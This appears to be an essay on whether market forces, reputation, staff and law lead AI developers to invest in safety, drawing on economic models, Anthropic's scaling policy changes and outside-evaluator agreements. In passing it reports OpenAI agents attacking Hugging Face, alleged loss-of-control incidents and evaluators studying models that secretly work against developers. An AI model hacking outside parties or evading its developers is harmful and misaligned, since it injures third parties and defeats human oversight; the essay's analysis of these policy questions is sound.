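The line between harm to customers and harm to other people isn't sharp. A false claim mostly hurts the user who acts on it, but it can also spread, and then platforms and public institutions have to spend time correcting it. When a hospital buys an AI system that leaks records, the patients lose their privacy. Faivre and Cen (2026) conclude in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the costs of cyberattacks fall mainly on victims and institutions, not on the developer or its users. In fraud and hacking, the attacker may even be a paying customer, who would prefer a model with weaker safeguards.

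AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, can turn an ordinary error into harm to third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that orders supplies. The agent could repeat a wrong order forty times before anyone checked. A wrong order can cost a rival supplier revenue and, if the item is safety-critical, put workers at risk, even though neither the supplier nor the workers agreed to let the agent act.

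Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasoning and revise their ratings. The experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, because developers face lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation but not the direct harm. Yet they assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and other rule-makers.

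AI users include customers, so users' vulnerability may give customers some reason to pay for safety, but buying a safer model protects them from only some harms. A customer can avoid invented facts by switching to a more accurate model. Switching to a model that refuses to help with weapons doesn't protect the customer from people who use other models. The experts also rated users as extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power in a few hands, which no one can avoid by choosing a different chatbot.

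The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years if companies and governments took no further precautions. Their definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are opinions, and forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, though for a stricter definition of catastrophe. Even if the chance were a hundredth of the experts' estimate, the expected harm would be large, and most of it would fall on people who neither bought nor sold the AI.

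### A safeguard that customers won't fund

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million a year. It would prevent $4 million of harm to the developer's customers and $30 million of harm to everyone else. Customers who knew this would together pay up to $4 million more for the safer model, so the developer would lose at least $6 million by adding the safeguard. The developer leaves it out, and society misses a net gain of $24 million.

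Better disclosure could raise what customers would pay for the safeguard, but only up to what it is worth to them. If they had thought it would save them $1 million, and an honest report showed that it would save them $4 million, they might pay up to $4 million for it.

The developer would gain from adding the safeguard only if it had to bear more than a fifth of the $30 million in third-party harm, because a fifth of that harm equals the missing $6 million. Over-blocking raises that threshold. If the safeguard also refused harmless requests, at a cost to customers of $3 million, customers would pay only $1 million for it. The developer would then have to bear more than 30% of the third-party harm to gain from adding the safeguard, although society would still gain $21 million.

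Customers may also care about harm to strangers. If they valued it a tenth as much as harm to themselves, they would pay another $3 million, but in the original case the developer would still be $3 million short. Each customer would also know that its own payment would hardly affect whether the developer could afford the safeguard.

By the same arithmetic, customers can end up protecting everyone. If the safeguard had prevented $12 million of harm to customers, they would have paid for it, and strangers would have been protected for free. This could happen with chatbot safeguards that firms want for the sake of their own reputations. Disclosure helps here, because customers have to know about the $12 million before they will pay. But strangers are then protected only from the harms that customers also fear.

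*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the problem as a market failure and gives the example of an AI system that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the psychological and social harm, so the cost of developing the product is less than its cost to society. The report adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that people always have some reason to avoid accidents that would hurt them, even when insurance covers their financial losses, but may have no such reason to avoid accidents that would hurt only others.

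### Why market forces may fall short

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an influential account of these incentives. They begin with an argument much like Daniela Amodei's. If a company knows how safe its product is, and customers can find out and prefer safer products, an unsafe product will sell for less or not at all. It could also damage the company's reputation and lead to lawsuits and stricter rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore invest in safety.

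They then explain that this may not be enough for AI, because neither customers nor developers may know how safe a complex model is. Customers could wait and see which models fail, but that would expose them and the public to the failures, and it's a poor way to learn about irreversible ones. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if customers would have rewarded it for spending more.

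Harm to third parties is a separate problem. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. Askell and colleagues give AI examples in which the buyer and the people harmed are more clearly separate. A court or government agency buys a tool for deciding who should stay in jail before trial, but if the tool is biased, it mostly harms the accused. Many AI systems together might reduce people's trust in what they read online, and it would be difficult to hold any one company responsible. AI could also harm future generations, who can't punish a company that exists today.

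In 2018 Microsoft asked governments to regulate facial recognition, for reasons like these. A company might prefer to sell a system that nobody could use to suppress political speech, but if it weren't liable for such misuse, the safeguards could cost it more than they were worth. A seller that asks for a law binding itself presumably doesn't expect customers to pay for the same protection.

Askell and colleagues also consider whether AI progress could come in sudden jumps that put one developer years ahead of everyone else. That developer could gain so much that customer feedback would hardly matter to it. They argue more broadly that competition to be first makes all these problems worse.

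Since 2019, customers and developers have learned somewhat more about AI models from system cards, outside evaluators and red-teaming, but this hasn't changed who is harmed.

### A model of who pays for safety training

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses theory rather than direct evidence to work out what profit-seeking companies would do under stated assumptions. In its scenario, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies that use the model to run customer-service chatbots. The model cuts the agencies' costs, but a chatbot that gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking could damage an agency's reputation or get it fined.

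Only the agencies bear these accident costs, but the provider still has a reason to care about them because it can charge more for a safer model.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. The provider and each agency bargain over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to add for its own use.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market sets their prices.

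An agency's cost for each unit it sells is c = a + b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety training data and a is the unit cost with perfect training. Imperfect training adds to that cost; b sets the size of the addition, and β sets how fast it falls as the data grows. Suppose a is 50 cents, b is 20 cents and β is 0.5. Going from 100 training examples to 400 lowers the unit cost from 52 cents to 51, but adding another 1,200 lowers it only to 50.5.

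The provider's data is less relevant to each agency than the agency's own data, so it gets less weight in the model. In one illustrative case, 10,000 of the provider's examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own. But unlike an agency's own data, the provider's data helps every agency, not just one.

#### Why competing firms do more than suits their industry

Each agency adds training examples until the next one would cost more than it adds to profit. If an example costs λ, and A is the profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises by one, the agency aims for a total of (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) examples, including the provider's. When the provider trains more, the agencies train less, but the total never falls.

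An agency with lower costs can sell more, but some of those sales are taken from its rivals and add nothing to the agencies' total. Each agency still gains from them, so it trains more than would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the provider.

Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate of how far each firm's training exceeds what would suit the industry. When five firms sell very similar products, rated 0.8 on a scale from 0 (the products don't compete) to 1 (they are identical), a small cut in one firm's costs raises its own profit 3.7 times as much as it raises the industry's. If β is again 0.5, each firm aims for about 2.4 times as much training as would suit the industry. With two firms and products rated 0.5, the excess is only about 21%.

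Industry profit doesn't count effects on anyone else, so this result doesn't mean the firms are too safe for society. Tsoy also uses a wider measure, market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the products to the firms' profit. By that measure, the five firms still do about 12% more training than is best, while the two firms do about 17% less. But market welfare doesn't count the harm accidents do to consumers, except where it costs the firms money.

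In an appendix, Tsoy adds this harm to the calculation and finds that it doesn't always raise the best amount of training. Safer models cause less harm per sale, but they also lower costs, which leads to more sales and more chances for harm. More training is better if it can remove most of the harm, but if much of the harm would remain even with perfect training, the extra sales could outweigh the improvement.

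#### Why the provider may do less

The provider pays for training before it negotiates fees, and then has to share the benefit with each firm. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $4 million and be worth $1 million to each of five firms that don't compete with one another. The training should go ahead, because it is worth $5 million in total. But if the provider can get only half of each firm's gain in higher fees, it earns $2.5 million and so loses $1.5 million. The firms would keep the other $2.5 million, so they could cover the provider's loss together, but each negotiates separately and none gains enough to cover it alone.

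This result is not certain because competition can also work in the opposite direction. A firm will pay more for an AI model that lets it take sales from rivals, and the provider gets a share of that too. In the economic model, the provider always trains less than would maximise industry profit when the firms still add training of their own. When the provider trains so much that they add none, it can train either too little or too much by the same standard. A provider with more customers has a greater incentive to invest, since the same training earns it fees from all of them.

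Tsoy considers a market with several providers, where customer firms can switch but doing so is costly. The option to switch lets firms bargain for lower fees, but the amount of safety training stays the same. This is because the provider earns less from its model overall, but still gains just as much from making it slightly safer.

#### What a minimum standard does

A regulator could set a minimum safety level for the firms' finished products. This changes nothing if the firms already exceed it; otherwise, they add the missing training, and the provider does at least as much as before. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider's model. The firms might then cut back on their training, but total safety wouldn't fall.

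A moderate standard for the provider can even raise the industry's profit, because it produces the training that the firms wanted but couldn't arrange to pay for. A very strict standard could make the provider leave the market or lead firms to stop using AI. These results assume perfect enforcement and depend on the model used. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could lower safety.

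#### What the model leaves out

Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. The model assumes that the firms are all alike, that AI doesn't let any of them drive the others out of business, and that more safety training never makes the product less useful. The last assumption suits a chatbot that should stop giving legal advice better than it suits Fable 5's new filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often.

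The model doesn't include disclosure either. Firms in it already know how safe the provider's AI is, so the results show what buyers would do once they have that information. Even then, third-party harm affects the outcome only if it costs the firms something. In the $10 million example, the $4 million of customer harm would count towards b, but none of the $30 million would. If the harm to strangers doubled and the firms' own costs stayed the same, nobody in the model would do any more training.

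### Customers who are also victims

A misused model can hurt the developer's own customers. For example, a bank that uses a model may lose money to fraudsters who use the same model. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors, with fraud and security flaws among its main risks. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a failure affecting much of the population can hurt the company or its customers as well as outsiders, although the company may still give it too little weight.

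If $8 million of the $30 million in the example fell on firms that use the model, customers would have $12 million at stake, more than the safeguard costs. Split equally among 100 customers, that is $120,000 each. A customer gets $40,000 of this only by using the safer model. It gets the other $80,000 whichever model it buys, because that benefit comes from fewer attacks by strangers. Acting alone, each customer would therefore pay $40,000 for the safer model, and the developer would again get $4 million in total.

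Customers could close the gap by acting together, or a few very large ones could make the safeguard a condition of their contracts. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have networks to defend, which may be part of why they helped Anthropic draft its severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. But attackers can move to a rival's model, and the banks would then get much less protection than they paid for. This reply applies best to fraud and cyberattacks on big companies. It applies much less to individuals who lose their savings to a fraudster, because they have no such bargaining power.

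### How much reputation protects strangers

Research on other industries suggests that customers who weren't hurt by an attack are less likely than one might hope to leave the developer whose model helped with it. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied how the share prices of British firms reacted when regulators punished the firms. The regulators made one public announcement in each case, with full details of the penalty, so the researchers could separate the effect of the fine from the damage to the firm's reputation.

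When firms were fined for misconduct that harmed customers or investors, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. But in an earlier version of the study, Armour and colleagues (2011) reported that announcing a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. They argued in a column for VoxEU that penalties should therefore be much greater for wrongs against third parties.

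Pollution is a close parallel, since it mostly harms people who aren't the company's customers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but by about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and added more recent cases. The losses were smaller in the newer data, and the part due to reputation was still insignificant on average.

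These studies cover ordinary violations, and an AI model that helped kill thousands of people would attract far more attention. OpenAI paused training after its models hacked Hugging Face, which also shows that a developer can react strongly to harming an outsider. But OpenAI had to worry about regulators, employees and the public as well as customers, so the pause doesn't show that customers demanded it.

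Reputational loss also depends on people knowing whose product caused the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that when an agent places a harmful order, the causes may include the vendor's web page, the model that followed it and the company that gave the agent authority to buy. Someone who gets help from a jailbroken model has good reason to hide it. To make up the missing $6 million, a developer would need to expect a reputational loss equal to a fifth of the harm to strangers. The financial and environmental studies found almost no such loss.

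### Staff who care about strangers

Employees may be a better safeguard than customers. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they consider false and call a kind of worst case. Many employees would rather not build something that harms others, and some at technology companies have protested over how their work might affect society. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them behave that way.

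Staff also affect profits, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. If a developer left out the $10 million safeguard and 12 researchers resigned over it, replacing them at $500,000 each would cost the developer the missing $6 million. Disclosure would help because employees who read a candid account of a model's dangers can object before release. The benefit would come from employees' consciences rather than customers' willingness to pay. It would probably be weakest at the least careful developers, where people who worry about safety are less likely to work. Employees who own shares may also lose money if they slow a release.

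### When a catastrophe would ruin the developer

A sufficiently bad disaster would destroy the company that caused it, so even a selfish developer has a reason to prevent one. But Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, about as much as Anthropic, runs a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would do $30 trillion of damage and wipe out the company. The expected damage is $3 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $150 million, so they have a financial reason to spend at most that much a year on removing the risk. They bear a twentieth of the harm, less than the fifth that would have justified the $10 million safeguard. The owners of a startup worth $150 million that ran the same risk would have a financial reason to spend at most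 $15,000 a year.

Fear of ruin therefore gives the most valuable developers a real incentive, and $150 million would buy a lot of red-teaming. The incentive is much weaker for a small company with a dangerous model. It is also weaker for terrible harms that would not ruin the developer, such as a $30 million fraud that nobody traces to the model.

Loss of control is a special case because a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the developer's executives and their families. The executives would have as strong a personal incentive to avoid it as anyone. But that incentive would protect the public only if they judged the danger correctly, and people who have chosen to build such systems may be more optimistic than most about the risk.

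A disaster could also ruin developers that had nothing to do with it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of how to regulate AI safety, notes that a disaster might provoke a government backlash and an "AI winter" that hit the whole industry. Every developer would therefore have a reason to want its rivals to be careful. It would also gain less from its own care, because a rival's disaster could still ruin it.

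## Whether rival developers respond with more safety

Anthropic has a reason to want careful rivals and has tried to influence them since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

When it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, in a race to the top that gave each a reason to strengthen its safeguards. The policies might then become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. Anthropic didn't mention customers there, but its chief executive has linked the idea to sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company wanted to prove that a careful developer could also do well in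 business, and to get AI companies competing over safety.

Rivals could follow to keep their customers and researchers or to protect their reputations. Suppose developer A adds a safeguard and some of developer B's customers switch to A. If B loses $50 million a year in profit and the safeguard would cost it $20 million, B will copy it. Researchers could also move to A, and B would then have to match A's practices or pay its researchers more to stay. Even if no one leaves, B could add the safeguard to protect its reputation if reporters and officials keep asking why it doesn't have one.

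Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a policy, but seldom whether it follows the policy. The company's own researchers can often see both. A company that worries only about outsiders may therefore copy a rival's policy but do little to follow it.

### What rivals have copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's, according to Anthropic. That fits the race to the top, but Anthropic is judging its own influence. All three companies were building models with similar dangers, so the other two might have written such policies anyway. Neither the timing nor Anthropic's account is evidence that customers were the reason. The policies were also fairly easy to adopt at that stage, because their strictest conditions applied to models nobody had built yet. Anthropic left the safeguards for its highest levels largely undefined.

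Filters against biological weapons are better evidence, because they cost money to run and annoy some legitimate users. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says some other companies have added similar filters against biological weapons, though it doesn't name them. If so, rivals have copied an expensive safeguard. But it mostly protects people other than their customers, who gain almost nothing from it, so fear of blame, expected laws or moral concern within the companies probably explain it better than demand does.

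California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform these rules. That is an achievement if true, but a rival that publishes a framework today may just be obeying the law.

Rival developers can publish system cards without reporting any safety tests. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2, a model it described as only slightly behind the best American ones. Its system card didn't mention any safety tests before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. The omission is more serious because anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, although Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.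 He was more worried about how American companies would react. A company can justify releasing a dangerous model by reasoning that others will exist anyway, so one more makes little difference.

The same issue reported that OpenAI had declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3 model. A rival's better system card seems very unlikely to prompt the same reaction.

### OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic

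The quickest imitation came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Altman also said that the need to slow AI development had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI was therefore already discussing a slowdown, but it promised evaluators this access only after Anthropic did.

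An incident seems to have influenced Amodei's proposals more than customers did. The reasons he gave were that AI was speeding up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which he thought every leading developer should treat as if it had happened to them. Staff probably influenced the proposals too. The essay followed the departure of researchers who had voiced fears about the technology, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

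Politics was also a factor by 16 November, when OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that it and five other companies had signed on 29 September. It did not mention Altman's promise, as thezvi pointed out. California also sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit probably came too late to explain the agreements, because OpenAI had said weeks earlier that it was finalising contracts.

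What OpenAI agreed to is much narrower than what Altman promised.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader.
- Transluce, a research lab, gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.
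- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the first job Amodei gave embedded evaluators in his essay. In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

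The agreements still go well beyond what OpenAI allowed before September. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave a team of three outside researchers a total of six days on site. Apollo's team will have four months. Anthropic's example was probably one reason OpenAI expanded access so much in three months.

Staff who want more openness have less influence if they can be fired for speaking to outsiders. Between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors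 needed to negotiate at all, given Altman's public promise.

Anthropic's own standard also limits what rivals can achieve by copying it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Since December 2025, Anthropic has run a joint business group with Accenture, one of its evaluators. A rival that copied Anthropic faithfully could end up with the same conflict of interest.

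### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a much more demanding commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had promised to stop training any model that crossed a set level of capability unless it was sure the model was safe. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called that version the policy's most significant update yet.

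Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's files from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

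Other statements emphasized rivals more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it hadn't made sense "to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

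This is the most damaging evidence against the rivalry premise, because it comes from the company that proposed the thesis. If customers rewarded safety strongly enough, a developer that paused for a good reason would keep many of them, and its rivals would feel pressure to pause too. Kaplan instead assumes that rivals would get ahead. Before the change, Anthropic had two and a half years to see whether anyone would match its promise.

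Cost seems to explain why some commitments lasted and one didn't. Anthropic said it could add the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels. A developer can still sell its newest model while running a filter, but a pause leaves it with no new model to sell. Customers who wanted early access to Mythos weren't asking for longer delays.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic discloses more than before. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It has also promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. But it no longer promises to hold back a model that fails safety tests.

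Critics think this could lead rivals to follow Anthropic by weakening their own safety commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. An earlier explanation of if-then commitments, quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, warned that responsible companies might keep to such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

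### Calls to slow down together

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. The first is outside evaluators, the only step Anthropic was prepared to take alone. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. He wrote that some forms of this agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

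Amodei presents the plan as a way to encourage a race to the top, but a company that expected competition to make the industry safe enough wouldn't need its rivals' agreement. In the same essay, he warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Quartz similarly concluded from his January 2026 essay that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. Amodei seems to think rivals will copy one another's safeguards but won't slow down unless everyone does.

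Some of OpenAI's staff want AI developers to slow down together. Leo Gao, a member of its technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios also listed obstacles to a slowdown: about 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

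Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic's conduct so far supports his prediction. Amodei published his call while METR was still working on the study that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a company that wants everyone to slow down but expects to lose if it slows down alone would behave the same way.

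*Coordinated Pausing*, published earlier by the research centre GovAI, sets out four versions of a scheme for developers to pause together. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, they agree in advance to pause, are legally required to do so, or share a single auditor. Only the loosest version relies on reputation in the way the race to the top does.

### A model of the race

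*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses economic theory to estimate how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. Gan assumes three identical companies that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, and keep to it. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

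A lab's payoff is

S × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B),

where S is the chance that no catastrophe happens at any lab, T is the month in which the lab finishes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, which makes later money worth less. B is what the lab is worth if it survives, and Π is a prize for commercial leadership, worth three times B. The chance of winning it, p, is a third if all three labs finish together. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance.

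Going slower gives safety research more time. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. But delay also means more months of living with dangerous models, so Gan works out how much danger one extra month removes on balance, and calls this the value of a month. Racing labs stop slowing down when it falls to

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the first part is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. A common rule that served the three labs' joint interest would keep slowing them until a month was worth only 0.25%. The gap has two causes. Each lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and each hopes to take the prize from them.

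| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% alone | 35% at its rivals | About 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
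| Finishing early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The lengths marked "about" follow from Gan's formula for finishing dates.)

A lab that slows down alone achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would. Gan's formulas imply that its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%, leaving it roughly a fifth worse off even though everyone is more likely to survive. If all three labs slowed down, each would be more than three times as well off as in the race. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Dario Amodei described in 2024.

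#### Where customers would come in

The payoff in Gan's model excludes the money labs earn from customers during the race. The model therefore shows the pressure that demand for safety would have to overcome, but not how strong that demand is.

The formulas imply, roughly, that a lab moving at the slow pace of the common rule would gain about 2.7% of its expected payoff for each month it sped up, after allowing for its share of the added danger. To offset that gain, customers who preferred careful developers would have to make each month of delay worth at least as much to the lab. If Anthropic's market value of $1.5 trillion measured its expected payoff, this would be about $40 billion a month, or seven times its monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The figure is only an illustration, because a share price reflects many other things, but customers' extra willingness to pay for safety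 is surely far below it.

Customers could have more effect through the prize, which is commercial and so consists largely of their future spending. If they cared less about which lab finished first and more about which was careful, finishing early would matter less. When Gan halves the influence of an early finish on the odds of winning, racing labs use 8% of their computing power on capability and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Demand for safety that strong would greatly reduce the risk, but it would still leave far more than the common rule would.

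Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, however, explained the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details would help others go faster. Both can be right, because a lab that publishes alone gives away its discoveries and gets none in return. Publishing flaws and jailbreaks, as Daniela Amodei recommends, would do little to change this competition.

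#### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the danger at full speed is instead 25%, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, so racing still matters, but much less than at 75%. The estimate of what customers would have to pay also falls, to about $7 billion a month, still more than Anthropic's monthly revenue.

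The model can't show that labs would race this fast, because Gan set the influence of an early finish at whatever level would make racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. No level does so when the danger is below about 12%. AI researchers surveyed typically estimate the danger at 5% to 10%, though not for a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous. The model's labs also can't change pace when a rival pulls ahead or an incident occurs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both changed course after the events of summer 2026. The direction of the result seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

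### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that dropping out would be worse. It says in its policy document that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. A company outside the race couldn't have shown that filters against biological weapons are affordable on a leading model. Altman would also have had less reason to match a promise from a company that wasn't a competitor.

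This argument has some support, since OpenAI did follow Anthropic on scaling policies and, partly, on evaluators. But a safety-minded company also adds another competitor to the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three. Suppose the third lab's example led all three to raise the share of their computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%. The labs would respond by putting the rest into capability, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%, roughly the same as with two labs and no increase in safety research.

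That comparison assumes nobody would take the third lab's place. If a less careful company would have filled the gap, there would be three labs either way, and Anthropic's influence on the others would be a clear gain. Nobody can observe which would have happened, and any developer, including one that has done much less than Anthropic to deserve the benefit of the doubt, can say that someone worse would replace it.

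## What liability, disclosure law and audits add to the market

A developer that slows down or spends more on safety when its rivals don't may lose ground to them, but a law applies to all of them. Disclosure law requires developers to publish information they might otherwise withhold. Auditors can check claims that buyers can't, and liability makes a developer pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. One drawback of the law is that a developer that may have to defend itself in court has a reason not to write down what is wrong with its product.

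### Duties to publish and report

A duty to publish works even when buyers are too trusting to punish silence, as the compulsory grade cards did in Los Angeles.

US federal law imposes no such general duty on AI companies. As CNA explained in September 2026, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to tell the public unless the behaviour causes a data breach, harms consumers or affects investors. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. These rules mainly protect shareholders and people whose data a company holds. If a jailbreak helps someone defraud other people, the developer may not have to report it under either rule.

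State and European laws go further, though each sends much of the information to officials and not to buyers.

| Rule | What developers have to do | Who sees the result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office gets the incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
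| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; a state office gets the incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test the models, including by attacking them; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Mostly EU officials, and firms that build products on the model | Duties in force since August 2025 |
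| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Mostly the company's own board | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

Under California's law, the largest developers must disclose how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone develop a biological weapon. CNA put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone won't deter a company of its size. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This helps meet a condition of Grossman's theory, in which buyers treat silence as a bad sign only because sellers can't lie.

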